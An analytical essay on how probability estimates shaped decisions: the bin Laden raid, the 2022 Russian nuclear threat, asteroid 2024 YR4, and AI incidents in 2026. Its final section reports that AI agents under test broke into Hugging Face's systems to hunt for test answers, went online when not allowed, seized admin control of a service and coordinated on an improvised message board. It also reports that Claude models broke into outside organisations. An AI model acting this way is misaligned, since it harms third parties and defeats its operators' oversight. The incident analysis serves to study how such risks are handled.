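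Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence* reports that some advisers liked a drone strike because it would limit the damage if the intelligence was wrong. But a small missile might miss, and even if it hit, the Americans might never know whom they had killed.

Only the raid could confirm who was in the house, and senior officials told Gorman and Entous that the need for a positive identification was the deciding factor. Doubt about the target was therefore a reason for Obama to choose the option that put the most Americans in danger. An estimate of 60 per cent would have had much the same effect as one of 80, since either meant a serious chance that an airstrike would kill the wrong people and the United States would never find out.

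The advice Obama received on 28 April did not follow the estimates closely either. According to Bowden's *The Hunt For 'Geronimo'*, Morell was among those who backed the raid, though he put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound at 60 per cent. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, opposed it. He called the evidence circumstantial, but he worried mainly that the raid would harm the war in Afghanistan, because half the fuel for American forces there came through Pakistan. He changed his mind and supported the raid the next day, about an hour after Obama had decided.

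Panetta came closest to naming a threshold when he concluded that the public would support an operation even if the odds were only 50-50. Every estimate in the table except the lowest meets that standard. Obama set aside his advisers' estimates and put the odds at 50-50. He told CNN that he had been inclined to act from fairly early in the discussions. He has not said what odds would have been too low, so it is unknown whether the 50-50 figure changed his decision.

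### A later verdict on Obama's judgment

In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser return to the raid and apply a test they call relative foresight. The test measures how well a leader predicted the results of a choice compared with other people who had similar information. They designed it to avoid arguments about how much bin Laden's death was worth or what the right probability had been.

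Friedman and Zeckhauser judge the estimates that bin Laden was in the compound by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's estimate of 50 per cent scores (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. The average for six estimates, Obama's and five from his advisers, is 0.15. Obama did worse than most of his advisers, and Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a "negative signal" about his foresight, though they do not say he should have refused the raid. They compare the case to betting half your savings on a coin flip and winning, which would improve your life without showing that you had judged the bet well.

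As at Pinatubo, one case is very weak evidence. If somebody else had been living in the house, Obama's score would still have been 0.25, but the average would have risen to about 0.47 and he would have looked wiser than his advisers. The lead analyst scored best in 2011 because he was the most confident and happened to be right.

Scoring Obama this way also assumes that fifty-fifty was his honest belief. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that he might have sounded doubtful to protect himself in case the raid failed. Hickok notes that the remark also turned the meeting from the intelligence to the SEALs, the plan and Pakistan's likely response. If Obama made it to change the subject, his score is weak evidence about his foresight.

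## The risk of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and by September was losing ground. That month Ukrainian troops recaptured much of the Kharkiv region in the north-east, and they were closing in on Kherson, a southern city where tens of thousands of Russian soldiers risked being surrounded. On 21 September President Vladimir Putin threatened to use "all the means at our disposal" to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. Nine days later he signed treaties annexing four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson. That autumn, American intelligence agencies told President Joe Biden's White House that in certain circumstances there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, though in the end it did not.

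American officials mainly feared that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon, which can be small enough to fit in an artillery shell and would destroy a military unit or a few city blocks.

Biden's advisers had to judge what Putin would do in a situation that had not yet arisen, whereas Obama's had tried to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. Putin could also change his mind after an American warning, or mislead the Americans about his intentions.

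### Two versions of the 50 per cent estimate

Journalists made the estimate public, relying largely on unnamed officials. The best-known version comes from Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024). Woodward, in *Excerpts From 'War'*, writes that the assessed chance of Russian nuclear use rose from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then to "a coin flip". According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, the book puts the chance at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces surrounded the 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, read the assessment in late September.

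*Biden's Armageddon Moment*, by David Sanger of the New York Times (2024), instead reports that the CIA put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent or higher only if Ukraine destroyed the Russian defensive lines and looked as if it might retake Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. A later New York Times investigation (2025) gives the estimate as 50 per cent if the Russian lines in the south collapsed. It dates the estimate to October, when American intelligence overheard General Sergei Surovikin, Russia's commander in Ukraine, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to keep the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea.

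In all these accounts, the 50 per cent estimate applies only if Ukraine first wins a major victory. The earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent was apparently for nuclear use overall. Part of the fivefold rise from 10 to 50 per cent therefore reflects a change in what was being estimated rather than an increase in danger.

The overall chance depends on how likely the condition is:

P(use) = P(use if the lines collapse) × P(collapse) + P(use otherwise) × P(no collapse)

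Suppose, with invented figures, that the Russian lines had a 20 per cent chance of collapsing, and that the chance of nuclear use was 2 per cent if they held. Using the CIA's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use if they collapsed, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or about 12 per cent, hardly more than the old estimate. If the chance of collapse were 60 per cent, the overall chance would be about 31 per cent. The CIA could therefore have kept its conditional estimate at 50 per cent all autumn while the overall danger rose and fell with the fighting.

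The risk also depends on which event the 50 per cent referred to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ukraine had a 40 per cent chance of surrounding the troops at Kherson, and that success would have a 25 per cent chance of opening the way to Crimea. In Woodward's version, where the 50 per cent applies to encirclement, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. In Sanger's, where it applies to a threat to Crimea, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. The versions also suggest different policies. If encirclement was the danger, Ukraine could reduce it by leaving the Russians a way out of Kherson. If the danger began with a threat to Crimea, Ukraine could surround the troops and then stop advancing.

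The evidence doesn't settle which version is right. Officials who spoke to Jim Sciutto of CNN support Woodward's. Sciutto's article *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* reports that the administration saw the loss of whole Russian units around Kherson as a "potential trigger". The Surovikin intercept fits Sanger's version better. The agencies may also have given similar odds for successive stages of one collapse.

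Few of the people involved have discussed the odds on the record. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* quotes William Burns, then director of the CIA, as saying in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk" in autumn 2022. *China dissuaded Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine* (Petrenko, 2025) quotes Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, as saying in January 2025 that "Even if the probability went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious. He may only have been giving an example. If he meant the overall chance, his 15 per cent is compatible with the CIA's 50 per cent and, with the 2 per cent assumed above, implies a 27 per cent chance of a Russian collapse.

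Officials disagreed about how significant the intelligence was. Bugos (2022) reports in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* that some thought the discussions might show Russia was genuinely considering nuclear use, while others saw no intent. Bugos also reports that Putin had not taken part in the discussions. According to the extract from Woodward's book printed as *ALL THE PRESIDENTS MEN* (2025), Sullivan often found "false precision" in intelligence figures but felt unable to dismiss this one. Sanger writes that nobody knew how to assess the figure's accuracy.

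### Warnings and war games

The United States began preparing well before the 50 per cent estimate. In May, Sullivan set up a small team to plan for unlikely but very damaging events, and the team wrote a playbook of responses to a Russian nuclear strike. Most of the dates below come from Bugos and a longer chronology by the Arms Control Association.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| May | Sullivan's team begins planning |
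| Late summer | The National Security Council starts a series of meetings on contingency plans |
| September | Blinken and Sullivan say publicly that Washington has warned Moscow in private |
| 21 October | Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, calls Sergei Shoigu, his Russian counterpart |
| 24 October | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, speaks to the head of the Russian general staff |
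| 4 November | China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposes the use or threat of nuclear weapons |
| 14 November | Burns meets Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara; Biden and Xi meet and oppose nuclear use in Ukraine |

Austin told Shoigu that the Americans knew Russia was considering tactical nuclear weapons and would not overlook the use of even the smallest one. According to Woodward, he also said that the United States had withheld some weapons from Ukraine and restricted the use of others, and that it would reconsider those limits. Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to threats. Publicly, the Pentagon mentioned only the importance of keeping lines of communication open, but an American official later confirmed the call's real purpose to the Associated Press.

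Two days later Shoigu called Austin and other defence ministers to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. American officials feared that Russia wanted a pretext for its own attack. International inspectors visited three Ukrainian sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

Burns told Sanger that Naryshkin seemed at first to think Burns had come to their meeting to negotiate an end to the war, and that it took some time to correct this. Burns then described the consequences of a nuclear strike without revealing exactly what Biden would do. Naryshkin swore that Putin did not intend one.

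The administration also asked countries that Moscow might listen to, especially China and India, to speak against nuclear use. Before Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, visited Beijing, officials prepared him to brief Xi on the intelligence.

Austin and Milley took Sullivan through war games in which each side moved in turn. The options for answering a Russian strike ranged from a warning shot that killed nobody to a conventional attack inside Russia. Biden told his advisers privately that he would not answer battlefield use in Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but he did not commit to any of the other options. Kennedy had agreed in advance to attack any Soviet site that shot down a U-2, and then had to abandon the plan. Biden avoided that problem, but he would have had to choose a response under much greater pressure if Russia had struck.

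The 50 per cent estimate passes the first two of the tests set out earlier, because analysts gave it in time and it reached the decision-makers. The third test is harder to pass for the warnings. A private warning does very little harm compared with a nuclear strike, so the action threshold for sending one is far below 5 per cent, and officials had already sent some when the estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent. The higher estimate probably made the effort faster and larger. According to Woodward, Biden responded to it by telling Sullivan to "get on the line with the Russians".

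### What stayed the same

The United States did not change its nuclear posture, meaning the readiness and positioning of its nuclear forces. On 4 October, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said officials had seen no reason to adjust it (Madhani and Miller, 2022, *Biden warns of nuclear ‘Armageddon’ risk as Putin’s threats are no joke*). The Pentagon still held this view in November. NATO went ahead with its annual nuclear exercise on 17 October, and its secretary general dismissed the idea of cancelling it. The Pentagon denied a Politico report that it was speeding up the delivery of upgraded nuclear bombs to Europe.

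US officials based the US nuclear posture on what Russian nuclear forces were doing, and they had seen no weapons move. There was a good case for keeping the posture unchanged even if Russian nuclear use was likely, because Biden did not plan a nuclear response and Moscow might have mistaken a higher alert for preparations to attack.

The lack of movement was only modestly reassuring, however. A senior official told Sciutto that the Americans would not necessarily notice Russia preparing one or two small weapons, which ordinary launchers already in Ukraine could fire. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Russia was preparing a strike. If American intelligence had a 90 per cent chance of spotting the preparations, seeing nothing would cut the estimate to about 2 per cent. If it had only a 50 per cent chance, the estimate would still be about 11 per cent.

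### Did the odds hold back arms for Ukraine?

Fear of escalation limited American arms deliveries both before and after the autumn of 2022. Austin's call shows that Washington was already withholding some weapons. Michael Evans writes in The Spectator that the administration was long reluctant to send ATACMS, missiles with a range of 190 miles, but became less so as its fear that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons eased. The dispute is over whether the higher estimate that autumn led Washington to send less than it otherwise would have.

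Illia Pavlenko, a former Ukrainian intelligence chief, says in Euromaidan Press' *Former spy boss* (2025) that fear of a nuclear strike did hold up deliveries. He says that the West suspended supplies after the Kharkiv offensive began and that the war might otherwise have gone quite differently. The dates make this hard to link to the estimate. The offensive started in early September, before even Woodward's date for the 50 per cent figure, and Euromaidan Press puts the suspension in September in one passage and in November in another. Most of the delays it lists concern new kinds of weapon, such as Leopard tanks and F-16 fighters. One of those weapons, the Patriot air-defence missile, was approved in December 2022, soon after the scare.

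The New York Times found that some American help increased in October, the month to which it dates the estimate, when the CIA covertly began supporting Ukrainian drone strikes on the port of Sevastopol, in Crimea. If a 50 per cent estimate tied to Crimea had led the US government to cut back its aid, it would probably not have begun supporting strikes there. The simplest reading is that the estimate reinforced existing limits. Ukraine might have received ATACMS sooner if the estimate had been much lower, but the available accounts don't show that an estimate of 50 per cent delayed the missiles any more than one of 10 per cent would have.

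The evidence on advice to Ukraine is no clearer. Milley warned of a "nuclear paradox": the better Ukraine did, the more likely Putin was to use a nuclear weapon. That autumn he suggested in a speech that Ukraine might negotiate while it was in a strong position. The New York Times links this idea to doubts at the Pentagon about supplying enough weapons for another offensive, so nuclear risk was at most one reason for it. Despite his suggestion, Ukrainian and American officers were soon planning the 2023 counteroffensive, which Ukraine's top commander wanted to strangle the Russian forces in Crimea.

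Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in November. If Washington had persuaded Ukraine to let them go, that would be strong evidence that the odds of nuclear use mattered. In The Kyiv Independent, the military analyst Michael Kofman gives a different explanation. He thinks Ukraine gave up the chance to block the retreat in order to avoid heavy losses in a battle that would have destroyed the city.

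### "Armageddon" and "I don't think he will"

On 6 October Biden told Democratic donors in New York that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. He said there was a direct threat of nuclear use "if in fact things continue down the path they've been going". The next day, the Associated Press reported in *Biden’s ‘Armageddon’ talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) that security officials still had no evidence of an imminent Russian strike. When a CNN interviewer asked Biden on 11 October whether Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon, he replied, "I don't think he will" (Liptak, 2022, *Biden says he doesn't believe Putin would risk using a nuclear weapon*).

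Taken literally, the two remarks are consistent. Someone who puts the overall chance of a strike at 12 per cent, or even 31, can call it a direct threat and still not expect it to happen. Biden also told CNN that by Armageddon he had meant the mistakes and miscalculations that might follow a first nuclear explosion. His warning therefore described three steps: Russian defeats, a tactical strike and a much larger war. If, to use invented odds, these had chances of 20, 50 and 10 per cent, each assuming the previous step had happened, the chance of the larger war would be 1 per cent, which is unlikely but still high enough to alarm a president.

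The remarks were a poor guide to the risk, though. "I don't think he will" fits any probability below one half, and a listener who heard only "Armageddon" could easily have imagined a higher one. The change of tone is also weak evidence that Biden's own estimate had fallen in five days, because he was speaking from rough notes at the fundraiser and his staff had since been trying to clarify what he said. He may not have had the 50 per cent figure yet. Woodward's dating would mean he had it before both remarks, but the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, circulated its analysis of the Russian discussions only in mid-October.

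Publishing the estimate would have had its own dangers. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thought even the Armageddon remark would show Putin he had succeeded in frightening the Americans. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said leaders must be very careful when speaking about nuclear weapons. Outside commentators were producing more and more probability estimates of their own. That October, the researchers Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery described flaws in these estimates in an article summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *NATO and Russia run nuclear war drills amid tensions over Ukraine*.

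### When the adversary can influence the odds

Pavlenko believes that Moscow manufactured much of the alarm. He says that when Russian counterintelligence discovers a Western agent, it may leave him in place and feed him documents about nuclear plans, knowing that they will reach Western leaders. In his account, the documents in 2022 suggested a strike somewhere over the Black Sea, and when the agent's handlers asked for details, Russia added to the alarm by lowering its official threshold for nuclear use.

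Parts of Pavlenko's account are doubtful. According to Euromaidan Press's own timeline, Russia formally lowered its threshold for nuclear use in November 2024, two years too late to have reinforced the scare. The American accounts also emphasise intercepted conversations, whereas Pavlenko describes planted documents. But Russian officers who suspected that the Americans were listening could have staged conversations as well. Earlier intercepts had correctly pointed to the invasion, so American access had been good, but Russia may have discovered it since then.

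The possibility that Russia staged the intercepts makes them much weaker evidence. Suppose the chance that Russia was seriously considering a strike was 10 per cent before the intercepts, and that serious consideration would produce such intercepts 80 per cent of the time. If they would appear only 5 per cent of the time when Russia was not seriously considering a strike, they raise the estimate to 64 per cent. If Russia would stage them 40 per cent of the time in that case, they raise it only to 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much an estimate can depend on a judgment about deception.

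If Moscow had learned that a 50 per cent estimate of nuclear use would halt arms deliveries, it would have had a strong reason to produce evidence supporting that estimate. The scientists at Pinatubo did not face this problem and could publish their alert levels, because publishing them could not affect the volcano. The safest responses to a nuclear threat are those that make sense whether or not it is genuine. Warning Moscow is one of them, since little is lost if the threat is a bluff. Withholding weapons is riskier because it gives Moscow what it wants even if it is bluffing.

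Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, describes how the West tested Russia's threats during the war. It sent slightly more powerful weapons or relaxed a restriction, watched for a reaction, and went further if Moscow responded only with words. This is a sensible way to learn about an adversary, because behaviour is usually harder to fake than talk. However, it is slow, and the delay hurt Ukraine. A series of safe steps also doesn't show that the next one will be safe, particularly if the danger is a sudden Russian collapse.

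### Why there was no strike

The absence of a nuclear strike is almost no evidence about whether 50 per cent was the right figure. The estimate was conditional, and neither version of the condition occurred, because Ukraine did not trap the Russian army at Kherson or threaten to retake Crimea. There is therefore no outcome to compare with the estimate. Even for an unconditional estimate, a single outcome would be very weak evidence, as at Pinatubo.

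It is just as hard to tell whether the American response worked. Blinken said there was "reason to believe" that China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Sanger found it unclear what, if anything, Xi had said in private. One of Sciutto's officials thought that pressure from China, India and others may have had some effect, but admitted, "I can't demonstrate this positively". Naryshkin's assurance to Burns is weak evidence, because he would probably have given it whatever Putin intended. The two men met after Russian troops had left Kherson, so their meeting cannot explain why Putin held back while the troops were in danger there.

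In *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025), Kühn reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, each can partly explain Russia's restraint. In *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026), he sets out what researchers still dispute. Evidence from Moscow could change researchers' understanding of the crisis, as the Soviet disclosures of 1992 did for the Cuban missile crisis.

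## Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. The estimated chance of an impact climbed to 3.1 per cent over the next seven weeks, then fell to almost zero a week later. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls the 3.1 per cent estimate the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger.

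The US government's 2022 playbook covered what to do after a Russian nuclear strike, but not what to do at different probabilities of a strike. For asteroids, space agencies had agreed in 2017 what steps to take when the probability of impact reached 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

### The thresholds of 2017

Two bodies endorsed by the United Nations share the work of preparing for asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and institutes that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the thresholds for action, which its members accepted in February 2017.

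| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
| Governments start planning on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible space missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

SMPAG chose 1 per cent for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Planning on the ground starts at 10 per cent because emergency planners need to know roughly which places are at risk. The minimum object size for this planning is low because an object of about 18 metres did surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, in Russia, in 2013. SMPAG chose round numbers to make the thresholds easy to use. Unlike Marzocchi and Woo in their work on Vesuvius, it did not weigh the cost of each action against the loss it might prevent.

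### From 0.05 per cent to 3.1 per cent and back

Three centres calculate the odds of asteroid impacts: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS. Most of the figures below come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned. The rest come from NASA, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and Sky at Night Magazine (2025).

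| Date | NASA | ESA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | about 0.05% |
| Around 22 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 7 February | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | about half the peak |
| 20 February | 0.28% | – |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 25 February | – | 0.001% |

In January the two agencies' estimates of the impact probability differed by a factor of two, mainly because the centres gave different weight to the same observations. The centres discussed which data to trust but kept their own methods, and their estimates agreed within a week. Having several centres also helped when wildfires forced NASA's laboratory in California to shut down its servers.

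The remaining differences between the three centres' estimates did not affect which steps were required. On 18 February the estimates ranged from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent, all above the 1 per cent threshold and below the 10 per cent one. Obama, by contrast, had to decide for himself what to make of conflicting estimates.

### Why the estimate rose before it fell

Astronomers could predict only a long, narrow region that the asteroid would pass through on 22 December 2032, and the Earth lay inside that region.

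Suppose the region is a line 1.2 million km long, and the asteroid is equally likely to cross it at any point. The Earth is 12,756 km wide, so it takes up 1.1 per cent of the line, which is the chance of an impact. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. If more observations shorten it to 100,000 km and still include the Earth, the chance rises to 12.8 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero. The real region has no sharp edges, so the published figures fell over a few days instead of all at once.

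At each step the Earth is more likely to fall outside the line than to stay on it. The 400,000 km line is a third as long as the first one, so the Earth has about a one in three chance of being on it. The impact probability is 3.2 per cent if the Earth is on the line and zero if it is not, so the weighted average is 1.1 per cent, the same as the original estimate.

The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (2025) quotes the society's chief scientist, Bruce Betts, as saying that the odds "often" rise before they drop to zero. "Usually" would be too strong. Of 1,000 asteroids with a 1.3 per cent chance of impact, 13 will hit. If 500 of them later reached an accurate 3.1 per cent, more than 15 would hit, which contradicts the original estimate. At most about 420 can reach 3.1 per cent, and at most 130 can reach 10 per cent. Rising odds seem typical partly because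 the asteroids that make the news are the ones whose odds keep rising.

A rise of this kind does not mean that the danger is getting worse. The asteroid stayed on the same orbit throughout, and it was always going to miss. People had more reason for concern at 3.1 per cent than at 1.3, but no more than if the estimate had started at 3.1. At Pinatubo, by contrast, the rising gas emissions in May showed that the volcano itself was changing.

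Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the odds of impact at NASA, also simulated how they might change. The formal warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), included such a forecast. By April the chance could rise to "a couple tens of percent", but it was more likely to drop below 1 per cent. In effect, the warning showed governments how much the estimate could change with new information, which is what Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted intelligence analysts to tell presidents.

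One of Farnocchia's forecasts fits the published odds less well. In mid-January, according to Borzych, he gave a 70 per cent chance that the impact estimate would pass 1 per cent. By the reasoning above, the estimate at the time would have to be at least 0.7 per cent, but NASA's figure on 21 January was 0.55 per cent. Either the simulation was slightly off or NASA's estimate was a little low.

### What crossing 1 per cent set off

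The three centres agreed on 27 January that the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent. NASA alerted other US agencies the next evening, and IAWN sent its formal warning on 29 January. A day later the UN's space office passed it on to member states. The warning was the first IAWN had sent outside an exercise. It is also the clearest example so far of an estimate changing what people did, because the rules would not have required a warning at 0.9 per cent.

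Observing the asteroid was the most useful response, and it did not depend on the 1 per cent threshold. Large telescopes were already following the asteroid in early January. In all, at least 63 telescopes and observatories contributed more than 500 observations, and astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope.

The asteroid also met the threshold for planning space missions, assuming it was larger than 50 metres; its estimated size at the time was 40 to 90 metres. SMPAG met on 31 January and concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". On 5 February it called specific mission recommendations premature and postponed the decision until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Like Kennedy after the Soviets shot down the U-2, SMPAG had agreed on a trigger in advance and then decided not to act on it.

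There was a good case for waiting, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few more weeks of observations would probably settle the question. Borzych reports that NASA expected to lose little time. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, later found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in early 2027, but he said that no one could currently prepare such a mission in time. The delay therefore probably did no harm in 2025. A similar delay could do harm if agencies learn to build missions faster, or if a similar asteroid fades from view while its impact probability is still 10 per cent or more.

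The chance of impact never reached the 10 per cent needed for planning on the ground. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided that it would next notify governments if the chance rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid became too faint to observe. Neustadt and Fineberg had wanted health officials to do something similar by saying in advance what evidence would make them change course. The chance fell below 1 per cent on 20 February, and IAWN issued its all-clear four days later.

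### Were the thresholds in the right place?

By the time the chance of impact reached 1 per cent, it was much too late to observe 2024 YR4 by radar. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while it is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, when the chance of impact was still far below 1 per cent. The asteroid was just then reaching level 1 on the Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by their size and chance of impact. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that a text message by 28 December would probably have led to a detection, which might have prevented the scare. The message would have had to go out within a day of the discovery, to a team of three who were away for the holidays.

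A radar observation costs very little compared with a space mission, so the threshold rule supports alerting radar operators at a much lower probability. This would produce more false alarms, but only two or three asteroids a year currently reach level 1. In April 2025 IAWN tested an automatic alert on another asteroid that briefly reached that level. The approach may become harder to sustain, because two new observatories should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes.

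A 1 per cent chance of impact was arguably too low a threshold for mission planning. Borzych makes a related criticism of international exercises, which traditionally start planning how to deflect an asteroid at level 1. A better rule would also consider whether the estimate is likely to change soon. SMPAG could start planning if the chance was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view, which is roughly what it decided to do. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the work on thresholds as "Completed and applied". That is generous, since SMPAG had postponed the one action its threshold required. Its plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft.

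### How the agencies told the public

Borzych describes the episode as generally a public relations success. He was working for the NASA office that coordinated the response, so his praise is weaker evidence than his criticisms. ESA released some information before NASA did, which led a few outlets to think NASA was not engaged. NASA staff needed approval from their superiors to post even basic summaries online, although the raw figures were already public. One suggestion was to approve a standard set of facts in advance.

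NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might strike. An amateur put a fairly accurate one online, and a newspaper redrew it to cover several countries that were not at risk. The official warning had already listed the regions on the possible path, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, so publishing an official map might have done less harm than leaving others to draw one.

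Journalists kept asking why the odds were changing. Jacobo (2025), in *Chance of asteroid striking Earth in the next decade rises to 3.1%*, reported for ABC News that the odds had "more than doubled in a matter of weeks". This was true, but it could easily make readers think the asteroid was becoming more dangerous. The forecast in IAWN's warning was a better guide, and news reports could have quoted it each time the odds rose.

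### The chance of hitting the Moon

Astronomers ruled out an impact on the Earth, but not one on the Moon. The estimated chance of a lunar impact rose to 3.8 per cent in spring 2025 and to 4.3 per cent in June, then stayed there because the asteroid was too faint to observe. The estimate for the Earth could have stopped changing in the same way if the asteroid had faded sooner.

Astronomers had not expected to see the asteroid again until 2028, but the Webb telescope observed it in February 2026. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the new measurement was accurate to 50 milliarcseconds, compared with 700 for the previous prediction. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass about 21,200 km from the lunar surface, and stresses that its orbit had not changed. Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the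 potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the asteroid cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

Astronomers asked for the telescope time even though no agreed threshold covered lunar impacts and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor them.

### Why this was an easy case

Astronomers understand the laws that govern an asteroid's orbit very well and share their observations publicly, so several teams could check the odds independently. Japan's space agency ran its own calculations and got slightly lower results. Biden's advisers had no comparable way to check the 50 per cent estimate for Ukraine.

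The agencies also had years to act, so they could wait for better data, unlike the officials who had to order vaccine in 1976. Nobody was trying to deceive the astronomers, so they could safely publish their thresholds, as the scientists at Pinatubo had published their alert levels.

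## AI incidents at the leading laboratories, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and they broke in to look for the answers, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations during similar tests.

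These were AI control incidents, in which an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaches limits its operator set. Staff had hours or days to decide whether to stop a test, shut down a model or warn somebody. The astronomers tracking asteroid 2024 YR4 had an up-to-date probability for each comparable decision, but the AI companies, in their published accounts, explain their decisions mostly by citing alerts, test results and judgments expressed in words.

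### The warnings before the break-in

The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published in August. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

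On 4 July heavy activity by the agents took an internal service offline. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders shut the service down, fixed the known weaknesses and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

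Stopping the run on 27 June would have caused little disruption. OpenAI later halted certain frontier training for two weeks because of the incident. If we assume, for illustration, that each day of halting ExploitGym would have been a tenth as disruptive as a day of that pause, a two-day halt would have been equivalent to 0.2 days of the pause, compared with the 14 days lost. Halting would then have been justified if the probability of a break-in was above about 1.4 per cent, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. If the halt had only an even chance of preventing the break-in, the threshold would be about 3 per cent. A responder who knew what the other team had seen in May would probably have estimated a higher probability than that.

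The on-call staff have a reasonable defence, though. If only one alert in 200 leads to a serious breach, halting a run after every alert does more harm than good. A short halt might also have achieved little. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, and agents were back online within about a day of the restart. If a halt had only a one in ten chance of preventing the break-in, the threshold for halting would be about 14 per cent, and a careful responder might well have estimated the risk to be below that.

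The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Agents had just found and used a previously unknown flaw, so they were quite likely to find another. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board, an important piece of evidence that responders had come across on 27 June. Some of the agents that set up a new board on 8 July had been through training while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. If asked on 6 July for the chance of another escape, these leaders would have answered without knowing that the agents were sharing what they learned.

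### From the break-in to OpenAI's disclosure

| Date in July | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of 13 | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs |
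| 20 | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

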